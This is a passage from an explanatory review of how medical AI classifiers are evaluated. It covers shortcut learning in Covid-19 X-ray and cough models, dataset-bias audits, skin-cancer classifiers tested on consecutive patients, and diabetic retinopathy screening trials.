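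To find the features behind the predictions, the team then used saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a network's output, and generative networks, which can produce altered versions of an image. The models relied on text markers, the corners of the image, the position of the patient and the outline of the diaphragm, in addition to the lungs or instead of them. One kind of marker was the small letter that radiographers add to show left or right. This letter is an obvious shortcut because its style can vary between hospitals, and in a dataset with one source for each label, a model can predict the label from the style.

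DeGrave and colleagues also trained models on the second dataset, whose images all came from a single region. They expected it to contain fewer shortcuts, but these models also lost accuracy on external data. Patients in the same region can still have their X-rays taken in different ways. Staff normally take a chest X-ray from back to front with the patient standing, but use a portable machine, from front to back, when someone is too ill to leave bed. Garcia Santa Cruz and colleagues point out that a model can learn to associate the type of view with severe illness, even when every image comes from one hospital.

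Testing on another hospital's images exposes a model that has learned one archive's lettering, but it may miss one that has learned to recognise portable X-ray machines, because other hospitals also X-ray their sickest patients in bed. Garcia Santa Cruz and colleagues give an older example from the US National Institutes of Health chest X-ray archive, where 80% of the images labelled as showing a collapsed lung were of patients who already had a chest drain, which is the treatment. A model that detects drains could do well at any hospital that treats collapsed lungs and still miss the untreated patients who need a diagnosis.

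The models probably did little direct harm. DeGrave thought clinical use was rare or nonexistent, since hospitals mostly diagnosed Covid-19 with laboratory tests. Several hospitals installed at least one of the models, COVID-Net, but it is unclear whether they used it for patient care or only for research.

### When label and source coincide

A convenience sample can normally support at least a feasibility claim, but not when every positive image comes from one source and every negative image from another.

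Even if Covid-19 left no trace on chest X-rays, a network trained on a merged dataset would still separate the two groups almost perfectly, because it could tell the archives apart, much as the network in Rafferty and Rajan's experiment did. A high score therefore isn't evidence that Covid-19 is visible on X-rays. Covid-19 pneumonia does show up on many X-rays, but radiologists knew that from looking at patients, and the networks' scores added almost no further evidence.

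Statistical correction can't remove the effect of the source when no source includes both infected and uninfected patients, because it relies on comparing the two groups within the same source. Matching would discard every patient, and there would be no comparable patients to reweight. Garcia Santa Cruz and colleagues knew of no technique that works without any overlap. If some overlap exists, developers can train a network while penalising it for encoding the source, and one group had some success with this on the merged dataset COVIDx.

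One easy but partial check, recommended by Roberts and colleagues, is to run a Covid-19 detector on X-rays from before the pandemic. Every positive result must be a false alarm, so a large number suggests that the model has learned something other than Covid-19. A low number is less informative when the controls in training also came from pre-pandemic archives, because the model may just be recognising old images.

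### Coughs and speech in the UK's national testing programmes

Other groups tried to detect Covid-19 from sound, which would have allowed screening by smartphone. Laguarta, Hueto and Subirana (2020), in *COVID-19 Artificial Intelligence Diagnosis Using Only Cough Recordings*, gathered coughs from 5,320 people through a website in April and May 2020. Coppock, Nicholson and colleagues (2022), in *Audio-based AI classifiers show no evidence of improved COVID-19 screening*, report that by July 2022, 93 papers had claimed that audio could reveal the infection, 44 of them with a performance score above 0.90. They ran a much larger study as part of the UK government's pandemic response.

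The researchers invited volunteers through two national programmes, REACT and Test and Trace. REACT, a surveillance survey, tested random samples of people from England's register of NHS patients. Test and Trace offered swabs mainly to people who had reported symptoms. Participants recorded themselves reading a sentence aloud, breathing out sharply and coughing, and the researchers linked the recordings to PCR test results. The final dataset covered 67,842 people, of whom 23,514 had tested positive.

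When the researchers split these people at random into training and test groups, as earlier studies had done, their best classifier had an AUC of 0.846. They suspected that this result was mostly due to how people had been recruited. The correlation between having symptoms and being infected would be about 0.15 in a general population where 2% are infected, but it was 0.66 among people enrolled because of their symptoms. A classifier could therefore do well by detecting from the audio that someone was ill, whether with Covid-19 or something else.

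To test this, they built a group in which symptoms could not be used to predict infection. They sorted people by recruitment programme, ten-year age band, gender and six items about symptoms and asthma, then took equal numbers of infected and uninfected people from each combination, leaving 907 of each. The same classifier's AUC fell to 0.619 in this group.

The researchers also assembled a test group to resemble the general population, in which 65% of infected people and 20% of uninfected people had symptoms. They used this group to compare the audio classifier with a simple program that used questionnaire answers about symptoms, age and other personal details.

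| Test group | Information used | AUC (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Random split of all participants | Audio | 0.846 (0.838–0.854) |
| Matched on symptoms and other factors | Audio | 0.619 (0.594–0.644) |
| Simulated general population | Audio | 0.733 (0.717–0.748) |
| Simulated general population | Questionnaire | 0.757 (0.743–0.771) |
| Simulated general population | Both | 0.787 (0.772–0.801) |

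In the simulated population, audio performs about as well as asking people only whether they have symptoms, which would give a sensitivity of 65%, a specificity of 80% and so an AUC of 0.725. Adding audio to the questionnaire raised the AUC by 0.03, more than chance would explain. But when Coppock and colleagues weighed infections prevented against people isolated needlessly, neither the questionnaire nor the combination was consistently better.

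The 0.619 is harder to interpret. It may reflect a faint sound that Covid-19 produces, or factors the researchers couldn't match on, such as background noise or unreported symptoms. Their exploratory analyses suggested the second explanation but didn't settle it. Training a new classifier on matched data raised the figure only to 0.635, so there is little sign that symptoms had been masking a strong signal.

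Recruiting through national programmes did not produce a target-population sample. People chose whether to take part, and most of those from Test and Trace had sought a swab because they felt ill. The study still had advantages over the merged X-ray datasets. The researchers knew how each person had been recruited and had recorded their symptoms. They also had both infected and uninfected people from each programme, which made the matching possible.

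The study also shows that an external dataset can share the original dataset's bias. Coppock and colleagues tested their classifier on recordings that another group had collected, in which 84% of infected people and 49% of uninfected people had symptoms. With those proportions, asking only whether someone had symptoms would give an AUC of 0.675. Their audio classifier scored 0.68, and the other group's classifier scored 0.66. The similar mix of symptoms could account for all of the external result, though someone who saw only that result might conclude that a modest Covid-19 signal had carried over to new people.

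### Tools for finding shortcuts

DeGrave and colleagues found the shortcuts by inspecting trained models. Since then, researchers have looked for ways to screen a dataset before training a model on it. *Data AUDIT* (2023) introduced a method for medical images, which researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) later extended to text and tables. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) describes the extended method, G-AUDIT, which gives two scores to every recorded attribute of a dataset, such as the patient's age or the year of the image.

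The first score, utility, measures how much the attribute reveals about the label:

utility = H(Y) − H(Y | A)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label Y, and H(Y | A) is the uncertainty that remains once the attribute A is known. After rescaling, 0 means the attribute provides no information about the label, and 1 means it determines the label completely. The second score, detectability, measures how well a network can predict the attribute from the image, text or table. For images, the team trains a separate network for each diagnosis, so that the network can't infer the attribute from signs of the disease. An attribute is a possible shortcut if both scores are high, because a model can then detect it and use it to predict the label.

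Drenkow and colleagues applied this audit to 25,331 images of skin lesions from a public archive, labeled benign or malignant. The riskiest attributes were the year of collection and the height and width of the original image, with utilities of about 0.05 and detectabilities between 0.86 and 0.89. Age had a utility of 0.035 but a detectability of only 0.11. The original image size was detectable even though the team had resized every image before the audit, and it probably indicates which camera or clinic an image came from. The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* (August 2026) gives the example of a dataset that combines images from a cancer clinic and a general skin clinic, which use different cameras. This is a milder version of the Covid-19 problem, since both clinics see some patients with benign lesions and some with malignant ones.

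A utility of 0.05 means that a mark and the diagnosis agree in about 63% of images, if half the lesions are malignant and half the images carry the mark. To measure the possible harm, the team added an artificial mark to the images, trained models on them, and then tested the models on images where the mark always pointed to the wrong diagnosis. At the utilities they had measured, the AUC dropped by about 0.2. That is close to a worst case, because the mark was perfectly visible and few real clinics would reverse a pattern completely.

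The audit can't show whether an attribute is a shortcut, so someone with clinical knowledge has to judge. In a dataset for predicting deaths in intensive care, it flagged missing temperature readings, but also the use of ventilators and of drugs that raise blood pressure, which may be legitimate signs of how ill a patient is. The audit also covers only recorded attributes. In a fully merged Covid-19 dataset, a column naming the source would have a utility of 1, making the problem obvious, but people who repackaged the images often left the source out.

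Inspecting trained models still reveals the old shortcuts. In *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026), researchers asked a general-purpose model to separate normal from abnormal chest X-rays in the CheXpert archive. One of the concepts it relied on most was "wiring", meaning pacemaker wires and heart-monitor leads, which show that a doctor already thought the patient was ill. Detection methods can also raise false alarms. *SHORTKIT-ML* compares 12 of them on artificial data and finds that three flagged shortcuts where none existed, though seven or more methods never agreed on a false shortcut.

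*RoentMod* (2025) describes a training method that reduces a model's dependence on shortcuts. A program edits a real chest X-ray to add a sign of disease, and developers train the model on both the original and the edited version. The patient, machine and lettering are the same in both, so they can't explain the difference in label. Models trained this way performed better on the archives that supplied their training data and on two others, PadChest and CheXpert. All of these archives are public, so the improvement still needs testing in patients from a clinic that would use the model.

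## Skin-cancer classifiers: from image archives to consecutive patients

Programs that classify skin lesions can learn from better labels than the Covid-19 detectors had, because a pathologist can examine a removed lesion under a microscope and say whether it is cancer. But doctors only remove lesions that worry them, so a dataset of biopsied lesions leaves out most of the moles, warts and rashes that people show their GP.

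### What archives hold and what GPs see

The best-known public source is the archive of the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC). Most of its images are dermoscopic, taken through a lit magnifier that shows structures beneath the skin's surface. *System for the Recognizing of Pigmented Skin Lesions* describes the archive when it had 41,725 images in ten diagnostic categories. Most were digitised slides from a skin-cancer clinic in Queensland and a university dermatology department in Vienna. These patients had already reached a specialist, who photographed the lesion and gave it one of the listed diagnoses. The archive has few images of inflammatory or uncommon diseases, and few of dark skin. Other collections come from online atlases, whose labels were often not confirmed by biopsy.

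Escalé-Besa, Yélamos and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the potential of artificial intelligence in improving skin lesion diagnosis*, enrolled 100 consecutive adults who saw a GP in central Catalonia about a skin problem. Seven had cancer, but only one had melanoma. Twenty-one had moles and 17 had seborrhoeic keratoses, which are harmless warty growths. The rest had complaints such as psoriasis, eczema, acne, scabies and ringworm. HAM10000, a popular training set of 10,015 dermoscopic images, has seven diagnostic categories. Only about 60 of the 100 patients had a condition that fits one of them, so a program limited to those categories would misdiagnose the other 40 or so.

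The algorithms entered in ISIC's 2019 competition also did worse on unfamiliar diagnoses. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* reports that the best algorithm's balanced accuracy (its average accuracy across categories) was 82.0% on familiar data and 58.8% on a set designed to reflect clinical variety.

### Diverse Dermatology Images

Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues (2022), in *Disparities in Dermatology AI Performance on a Diverse, Curated Clinical Image Set*, tested three classifiers on 656 photographs of biopsied lesions from Stanford's clinics. To find people with dark skin (types V and VI on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale), they searched the records of biopsied patients who described themselves as Black, Hispanic or Latino. They then matched each lesion to one in a light-skinned patient, with the same diagnosis, sex and a similar age where possible. Patients with intermediate skin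 tones whom they found in the process formed a third group. The team built the dataset to compare skin tones, and called it a convenience sample in *Disparities in Dermatology AI* (Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues, 2021), which describes a smaller version.

The table shows how well each classifier separated malignant from benign lesions, as an AUC.

| Classifier | Original test | All 656 images | Common diseases only | Light skin | Dark skin |
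|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelDerm | 0.93–0.94 | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| DeepDerm | 0.88 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| HAM 10000 | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

Dark skin explains only part of the decline, since the AUC on light skin alone was 0.20 to 0.30 below the original figure. Removing uncommon diseases raised the AUC by 0.04 to 0.09. Much of the remaining decline probably comes from the benign lesions, which had all looked suspicious enough to biopsy. The type of image also matters for the HAM 10000 classifier, which had trained only on dermoscopic images, whereas this test used ordinary close-up photographs.

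The difference in performance between skin tones could, however, be dangerous for an individual patient with dark skin. At the threshold derived from its developers' data, DeepDerm flagged 69% of cancers on light skin and 23% on dark skin.

### Difficult cases chosen on purpose

*Limits of Artificial Intelligence Models for Skin Cancer Diagnosis in Realistic Settings* (Anriot et al., 2026) compared three AI models with 652 doctors on 1,117 cases. The cases came from a dermoscopy testing platform whose compilers had deliberately included rare and difficult lesions and kept images of uneven quality. Each case had a dermoscopic image, an ordinary photograph and patient details, and the models and doctors chose among nine diagnostic categories.

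| Reader | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Doctors with over 10 years of dermoscopy experience | 74.2% |
| PanDerm, using dermoscopic images only | 72.2% |
| PanDerm, using photographs and patient details as well | 66.3% |
| All doctors | 65.9% |
| Doctors with under a year of experience | 59.1% |
| Older neural network | 56.7% |

PanDerm is a foundation model, a large network with broad pretraining. The ASCO Post's *Expert Dermatologists Outperform AI Foundation Models in Real-World Skin Cancer Diagnosis* reports that the image-only version had an AUC of 0.91 on the simpler task of telling benign from malignant lesions, compared with 0.78 for the doctors' consensus. The model's specificity was 94% and its balanced accuracy was 0.82, which implies a sensitivity of about 70%. The most experienced doctors had the highest sensitivity.

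The doctors and models classified cases from the same pool, so the comparison is reasonably fair. But the compilers chose the proportions of each diagnosis, so 72.2% does not estimate PanDerm's accuracy in any clinic. A different mix of cases could easily reverse a two-point gap.

### MIDAS: patients about to have a biopsy

For *Multimodal Image Dataset for AI-based Skin Cancer (MIDAS) Benchmarking*, Chiou, Omiye and colleagues enrolled 796 patients at Stanford and the Cleveland Clinic between 2020 and 2023, before anyone knew their diagnoses. Patients qualified if a dermatologist thought a lesion needed a biopsy, or if a remote consultation had found a worrying lesion and referred them to the clinic. The team photographed 1,290 lesions and used the 1,046 with biopsy results for the main analysis. They ran four published models at their original thresholds.

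| Model and task | Measure | Original study | MIDAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADAE, melanoma or not | AUC | 0.857 | 0.82 |
| | Sensitivity | 96.8% | 96.9% |
| HCI, malignant or not | Sensitivity | 58.7% | 58.2% |
| | Specificity | 93.3% | 77.5% |
| ModelDerm, malignant or not | Sensitivity | 62.7% | 46.8% |
| | Specificity | 90.0% | 79.0% |
| DeepDerm, three categories | Accuracy | 72.1% | 43.3% |

ADAE kept its sensitivity in MIDAS, but its specificity was only 13.1%, meaning it flagged about 87% of the lesions it should have cleared. Its developers had set the threshold to catch at least 95% of melanomas and intended ADAE for lesions that a doctor already suspected of being melanoma. Specificity rose only to 17.0% when Chiou and colleagues restricted the test to moles, melanomas and related growths, so the many other kinds of lesion in MIDAS, which they partly blame, can't be the main reason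 it was low.

The Stanford dermatologists who ordered the biopsies recorded their most likely diagnosis beforehand. These diagnoses had a sensitivity of 78.4% and a specificity of 80.0% for malignancy. Unlike the models' predictions, they were based on examining the patients in person.

### Eleven prospective melanoma studies

*Prospective Evidence on Artificial Intelligence−Assisted Melanoma Diagnostics* (Laiouar-Pedari, Kühn and colleagues, 2026) pooled 11 studies that enrolled consecutive patients in clinics. All the studies used biopsy to confirm melanoma. For benign lesions, some used biopsy and others used follow-up or expert opinion. Average sensitivity was 80.9% for AI and 78.6% for dermatologists, and average specificity was 75.6% for AI and 75.3% for dermatologists.

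These averages are less certain than they appear. Only five studies tested AI alone, and they supplied ten results, with sensitivities from 16.4% to 100%. Four of the ten came from a single study of one product, DERM. The dermatologists' average comes from a different set of studies. In the three studies that compared AI with dermatologists in the same clinical setting, AI had higher specificity and similar or lower sensitivity. In one of these, by Winkler and colleagues, AI detected 31 of 38 melanomas and dermatologists detected 32. Specificity was 88.9% for AI and 72.1% for dermatologists.

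Consecutive enrolment did not give these studies the full range of patients either. Nine of the 11 accepted only pigmented lesions, growths of pigment cells, or lesions that doctors suspected of being melanoma. Laiouar-Pedari and colleagues therefore expect sensitivity to be lower and specificity higher in routine practice. They see a similar effect in dermatologists' results over time. A 2008 meta-analysis found that dermatologists had a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 91%, which may partly reflect the more obvious melanomas and simpler benign lesions in older studies.

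### One hundred consecutive patients in Catalonia

The Catalan researchers accepted any skin complaint that a GP could photograph. They tested Autoderm, a commercial program that lists the five most likely of 44 skin diseases, on patients from six primary-care centres. Two dermatologists looked at each image, and a third settled the 37 cases where they disagreed. Biopsies confirmed the seven cancers.

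Autoderm's first suggestion was correct in 39% of cases, against 64% for the GPs and 72% for the dermatologist who handled the remote consultation. That dermatologist's opinion was also part of the reference standard, so the 72% is probably too high. The 11 GPs had volunteered and were interested in dermatology, so they may have been better than average.

In its developers' own test, Autoderm's first suggestion had been correct 49.3% of the time. The decline to 39% seems to come almost entirely from diagnoses outside the 44 diseases that the program could identify. Eighteen patients had such a condition, most often granuloma annulare or a blistering eczema of the hands and feet. Among the other 82, the first suggestion was correct 48% of the time, nearly the same as in the original test. Adding the missing diseases, as Escalé-Besa and colleagues recommend, is therefore a sensible first step.

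The study included too few cancers to measure Autoderm's accuracy on them precisely. Autoderm listed the correct diagnosis for five of the seven, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 29% to 96%. If one patient in 100 has melanoma, measuring a sensitivity of about 90% to within five points would take about 14,000 consecutive patients. The need for so many patients is the main practical argument for adding extra cancers to a test set. The study also had only four patients with skin types IV to VI, and the GPs did not record how many people declined to take part.

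*Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis*, a review of 18 studies, found that accuracy was substantially lower in community and smartphone settings than in specialist ones.

### DERM in UK care

DERM, made by the London company Skin Analytics, has been tested on far more patients than the other programs. It is for adults referred urgently by a GP for suspected skin cancer. About 6% of these patients turn out to have it. Staff photograph the lesion with a smartphone and a dermoscopic lens. If DERM classifies it as benign, the patient can leave the urgent pathway. Otherwise an NHS dermatologist reviews the case.

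The largest figures come from the manufacturer, Skin Analytics. *Real-world performance of a CE Class III Artificial Intelligence*, by McLauchlan, Jacklin and colleagues, all company employees, covers patients in 31 primary and secondary care pathways between December 2023 and November 2025. Sensitivity was 96.9% for melanoma, 98.1% for squamous cell carcinoma and 97.9% for basal cell carcinoma. A dermatologist reviewed every lesion, including those that DERM classified as benign, so the company could count cancers that DERM missed and the dermatologist caught, but not those that both missed.

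The results also leave out some patients. The company evaluated 150,854 people, but DERM assessed only 116,419 lesions, so at least 34,000 people had no lesion assessed by DERM. Of the lesions it assessed, 22.5% had no confirmed outcome.

The Department of Health and Social Care commissioned an independent evaluation at four NHS sites, covering 9,649 patients between February 2022 and April 2023. The consultancy Unity Insights ran it with the University of Surrey, according to Skin Analytics' *Over 230,000 patients assessed across the UK*. *Evaluation of Deep Ensemble for the Recognition of Malignancy (DERM)*, a summary from the regional research collaboration NIHR ARC KSS, reports melanoma sensitivities above 90% at all the hospital sites. Dermatologists reviewed the cases DERM would have discharged and kept 754 of them (36%) in the pathway. Seven of the 754 had cancer, mostly low-risk basal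 cell carcinoma. That is about one cancer for every 300 patients DERM would have discharged.

Another consultancy, Edge Health, compared DERM with dermatologists in *Evaluating Pathways for AI Dermatology in Skin Cancer Detection*. It used data on 33,693 lesions from UK care, including 835 melanomas, and took the dermatologists' accuracy from published studies. Philpott (2024), in *NHS report touts effectiveness of Skin Analytics’ DERM AI melanoma tool*, gives the negative predictive value, the share of lesions judged benign that were benign, as 99.8% for DERM and 98.9% for dermatologists seeing patients in person. This measure rises as a disease becomes rarer. Calling every lesion in the DERM group benign would give 97.5% for melanoma. The comparison is therefore fair only if melanoma was equally common in the published studies.

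In May 2025 England's health guidance body, NICE, allowed the NHS to use DERM for three years while the company collects more evidence. The guidance, *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025), requires a healthcare professional to review results for people with black or brown skin, because most of the evidence comes from white patients. It also requests evidence on the share of referred lesions DERM can assess. NICE last reviewed the guidance in March 2026 and kept these recommendations.

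### Why biopsy selects the wrong patients

In the manufacturer's data, specificity depends heavily on whether only biopsied lesions are counted. DERM correctly classified 87.1% of the lesions that dermatologists had judged benign by eye, but only 23.7% of the benign lesions that were biopsied, which is the specificity a study limited to biopsied lesions would have reported. The widths of the published confidence intervals suggest that roughly one benign lesion in eight was biopsied, which would put specificity across all benign lesions at about 79%. ADAE's specificity of 13.1% in MIDAS was likewise measured on benign lesions that had already worried a dermatologist.

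A biopsy-only rule also excludes any cancer that the doctor mistook for something harmless. If the program tends to miss the same cancers, its measured sensitivity will be too high.

Removing every lesion would allow a tissue diagnosis for each one, but few patients would agree to surgery for an ordinary mole. Expert opinion from photographs is easier to get but less reliable, and a program tested against it would be marked correct whenever it repeated the experts' mistakes. When Daneshjou and colleagues asked three dermatologists to judge the Stanford photographs, their majority vote identified 71% of the biopsy-proven cancers, and only 59% of those on dark skin.

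Researchers can label unbiopsied lesions better by checking later whether the lesion has changed or the patient has returned with cancer. The UK evaluators found no sign of wrongly discharged patients returning within six months. That is reassuring, but six months is short for a slow-growing cancer, and a patient may go to another hospital. Linking patients to a cancer registry for several years would catch more of these cases, but also cancers that appeared after the original visit. Breast-cancer screening has the same problem of incomplete verification.

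### Matching the training data or broadening it

Developers could respond to these failures by training on the groups their data lack. Daneshjou and colleagues continued training (fine-tuned) two of their classifiers on the Stanford images. DeepDerm's AUC rose to 0.72 on light skin and 0.74 on dark skin, and the HAM 10000 classifier's rose to 0.74 and 0.77. In the 2021 version, they had tried three training methods meant to even out performance across groups without adding images, and the gap had remained. Together, these results are good evidence that the missing patients mattered, although the improvement may be smaller in patients other than those biopsied at Stanford.

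Local data also helped at a university hospital in Brazil. Bezerra, Thyago and colleagues (2025), in *DermAI*, found that models trained on PAD-UFES-20, another Brazilian collection of smartphone images, averaged 50% accuracy on the hospital's patients, while models trained on the hospital's images averaged 80%. Some of that gain may come from memorised lesions, because the hospital's 3,401 images show only 200 lesions and the paper doesn't describe keeping each patient's images in either the training set or the test set. Training on both collections, after removing poor images from PAD-UFES-20, gave 85%.

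*Disease Burden over Skin Tone* (Kunwor, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for broad training data. The study trained a simple classifier on top of each of four pretrained networks, which were left unchanged. The network pretrained on skin-cancer archives had a balanced accuracy of 0.62 on cancer images but 0.21 on SCIN, a US collection of mostly non-cancerous skin complaints in seven categories, where guessing would score 0.14. On SCIN, DermLIP and MONET, which had learned from a broad range of dermatology images and text, scored 0.36 and 0.34. Even DINOv3, pretrained on everyday images without specialized dermatology training, scored 0.31.

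DermLIP reached 0.41 with just ten labelled examples per category, so a broadly pretrained model may need few local images to get most of the available benefit. But 0.41 is far too low for clinical use. The cancer network also differed from the others in design and amount of pretraining, so narrow training may not be the only reason it did worse.

Kunwor and colleagues conclude that the mix of diseases matters more than skin tone. On the Stanford images, they found accuracy gaps of 0.10 to 0.18 between skin-tone groups, but accuracy was not always lowest for the darkest skin. This seems to conflict with the earlier results on the same images. One likely reason is that they trained the final classifier on some of the Stanford images, a mild form of the fine-tuning that had already closed the gap for Daneshjou's team. Their test also had only 55 to 77 images per group, too few to rule out a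 disadvantage for dark skin.

The MIDAS results support both approaches. ModelDerm, which was trained largely on South Korean patients, did slightly better on skin types III to VI than on lighter skin. ADAE was trained on images from more institutions than the other three models, and its AUC fell by only 0.04. But it still flagged 87% of the lesions that were not melanoma, because its threshold was unsuitable for these patients despite the broad training data. Choosing a suitable threshold requires results from the clinic's own patients, including those whose lesions nobody would biopsy.

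## Diabetic eye screening: trials in the intended patients

Diabetic retinopathy is damage that diabetes does to the small blood vessels of the retina. It can cause blindness, but treatment works best before people notice anything wrong, so health services photograph the retinas of people with diabetes every year or two. A target-population study is easier here than for skin cancer. A clinic's list of patients with diabetes can serve as the sampling frame, everyone on it is due the same photographs whether or not a doctor suspects a problem, and researchers can check every result against better photographs instead of surgery.

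### Public photographs and early results

The largest well-known public dataset comes from EyePACS, a network through which US primary-care clinics send retinal photographs to remote graders. Kaggle released 88,702 of these photographs for a competition in 2015. Messidor holds 1,200 photographs from three French hospital eye departments, and a later version, Messidor-2, holds 1,748. The EyePACS patients are closer to a screening population than the Messidor patients, but neither source provides the medical histories needed to tell which patients fit a tool's intended use.

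In 2016 Gulshan and colleagues at Google trained a network on more than 128,000 retinal photographs. *A Roadmap for National Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Croatia* gives its sensitivity as above 96% and specificity as above 93% on two test sets, while *Artificial Intelligence in Diabetic Retinopathy and Diabetic Macular Edema* gives 90.3% and 98.1%. The figures differ because Gulshan's team reported results at two thresholds, one chosen to catch more disease and the other to raise fewer false alarms. A forerunner of the program IDx-DR had 96.8% sensitivity and 87% specificity on the Messidor-2 dataset, according to *Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Early Diagnosis of Retinal Diseases*.

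### The IDx-DR trial, step by step

Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, tested IDx-DR on the patients it was meant for. Abràmoff's company, IDx, made the program and paid for the trial.

The design started from the intended use of IDx-DR, which works without a doctor. Staff at a primary-care practice photograph both eyes, and within seconds the program reports whether the patient has "more than mild" disease. The team defined this as level 35 or higher on a standard research scale, or swelling of the macula, the central part of the retina. US guidelines recommend a specialist's evaluation for patients with more than mild disease and another check in a year for those without it, so the program's two outputs match the decision the practice has to make.

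Ten US primary-care practices enrolled 900 people between January and July 2017. The practices' own staff took the photographs. They had to confirm that they had never photographed eyes before, and they received four hours of training.

Participants were at least 22 years old and had diabetes but no previous diagnosis of retinopathy. The trial excluded people with blurred vision, floaters or persistent vision loss, and people with a history of serious retinal disease or treatment for it. These exclusions follow from the intended use, since such patients need an eye specialist regardless of the program's result. The published count starts with the people who enrolled, so it doesn't show whether the practices invited every eligible patient or how many declined.

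The protocol also allowed enrichment, the deliberate recruitment of extra people likely to have the disease. Midway through the trial, a statistician who could not see the program's outputs or anyone's disease level started enrichment, and the practices began to seek patients with poorly controlled blood sugar. Of the 819 people in the final analysis, 319 joined this way. About 32% of them had more than mild disease, compared with 19% of the other 500. Abràmoff and colleagues adjusted the specificity for enrichment, which raised it from 89.5% to 90.7%. They did not adjust the sensitivity, which may be slightly too high if the extra cases were more severe.

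An outside contractor locked the program and its threshold before the trial, did all the maintenance, and held the images and results. IDx therefore could not adjust the program in response to early results.

The reference standard came from the Wisconsin Fundus Photograph Reading Center, which had graded retinopathy for many earlier trials. Its certified photographers dilated each participant's pupils and took stereoscopic photographs covering more than twice as much of the retina as the images given to the program. They also scanned the macula with optical coherence tomography, which shows the retina in cross-section. Three readers graded the photographs by majority vote without knowing the program's output.

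The team decided in advance that the trial would succeed if it could rule out a sensitivity below 75% and a specificity below 77.5%. The paper's abstract instead compares the results with 85% and 82.5%, the values the team had used to calculate how many people to enroll. The measured sensitivity was 87.2%, but its 95% interval runs from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the trial does not establish that the true sensitivity is above 85%.

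| Stage | People |
|---|---|
| Enrolled | 900 |
| Completed all procedures | 892 |
| Received a grade from the reading centre | 852 |
| Also received a result from the program | 819 |
| Of these, had more than mild disease | 198 (program flagged 173) |
| Of these, did not | 621 (program cleared 556) |

The program flagged all 16 people with proliferative retinopathy, the most advanced stage, in which fragile new blood vessels grow. If the program had been wrong about all 40 people without a reading-centre grade, its sensitivity would have been 80.7%, and the trial would still have met its goals.

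The 73 people who completed the procedures but lacked a usable grade or result differed from the 819 in the final analysis. Nearly half of the 73 had a cloudy lens or one that graders could not assess, compared with about a tenth of the 819. Black participants made up 47% of the 73 and 28% of the 819. The paper describes the difference in race as not significant, but a simple comparison of the two shares suggests it is unlikely to be due to chance.

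Specificity was no lower in the trial than in the laboratory, but sensitivity was below the 97% that the program's almost identical forerunner had achieved there, as Abràmoff and colleagues expected. They give three likely reasons for the lower sensitivity: the reading centre could see disease outside the program's field of view, novices took the photographs for the program, and the trial had less selection and spectrum bias. Only the last reason concerns the choice of patients, and the trial data can't separate the effects of the three.

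### Photographs that a program cannot grade

A program may be unable to assess a photograph because the patient has a cataract or a small pupil, or because the picture is dark or blurred. Researchers must then decide how to count that patient, and their choice can greatly change the reported accuracy.

Suppose a tool examines 100 diseased eyes. It can't grade 20 of them, and it finds disease in 72 of the other 80. Its sensitivity is 90% if the researchers drop the 20, and 72% if they count them as missed. If the clinic refers every ungradable eye to a specialist, 92 of the 100 reach one, and the sensitivity is 92%. But the clinic then also refers healthy eyes that the tool can't grade, which lowers specificity. If the tool can't grade 10 of 100 healthy eyes and clears 81 of the other 90, its specificity is 90% if the researchers drop the 10, and 81% if the clinic refers them.

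The same calculation is possible for IDx-DR. Staff retook poor photographs, then dilated the patient's pupils and tried again if necessary, but 33 people still got no result. Ten of them had more than mild disease.

| Treatment of ungradable cases | Example: sensitivity | Example: specificity | IDx-DR: sensitivity | IDx-DR: specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 90% | 90% | 87.4% | 89.5% |
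| Count them as not flagged | 72% | 91% | 83.2% | 89.9% |
| Refer them | 92% | 81% | 88.0% | 86.3% |

The IDx-DR figures are raw counts, not adjusted for enrichment. They vary little between rows because only 4% of participants got no result. The right row for a clinic depends on what it does with patients who get no result. Leaving them out of the calculation doesn't match what any clinic does.

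### Google's system in Thai clinics

*Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019) tested a Google algorithm on 25,326 photographs from Thailand's national screening programme. The patients came from the population Google hoped to serve, but the test used only gradable photographs.

Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses using Google's system at 11 clinics. The fieldwork took place in the provinces of Pathum Thani and Chiang Mai, according to Google's *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*. MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab* reports that the system rejected more than a fifth of the images. It had been trained on high-quality scans, and its developers had set it to reject poor ones to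 protect its accuracy. The nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in bad light.

Patients whose images the system rejected had to see a specialist on another day, even when the nurse saw no sign of disease. Slow internet connections also delayed results, and one nurse described screening only ten patients in the first two hours of a morning. Still, patients had previously waited up to ten weeks for a specialist to read their photographs, so a system that gave most of them a same-day answer could be an improvement.

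*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) measured accuracy in the same national programme. The researchers recruited patients from the national diabetes registry who were due for screening at nine primary-care sites, and included 7,651 of the 7,940 they assessed. The system was accurate in these intended patients, with a sensitivity of 91.4% and a specificity of 95.4% for sight-threatening disease. The regional retina specialists who checked each image had a similar specificity but a lower sensitivity, 84.8%. The researchers excluded patients whose eyes staff could not photograph. Patients with ungradable images, retinopathy or poor vision, who made up 31.5% of everyone screened, still needed referral to a specialist.

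### Seven algorithms on US veterans

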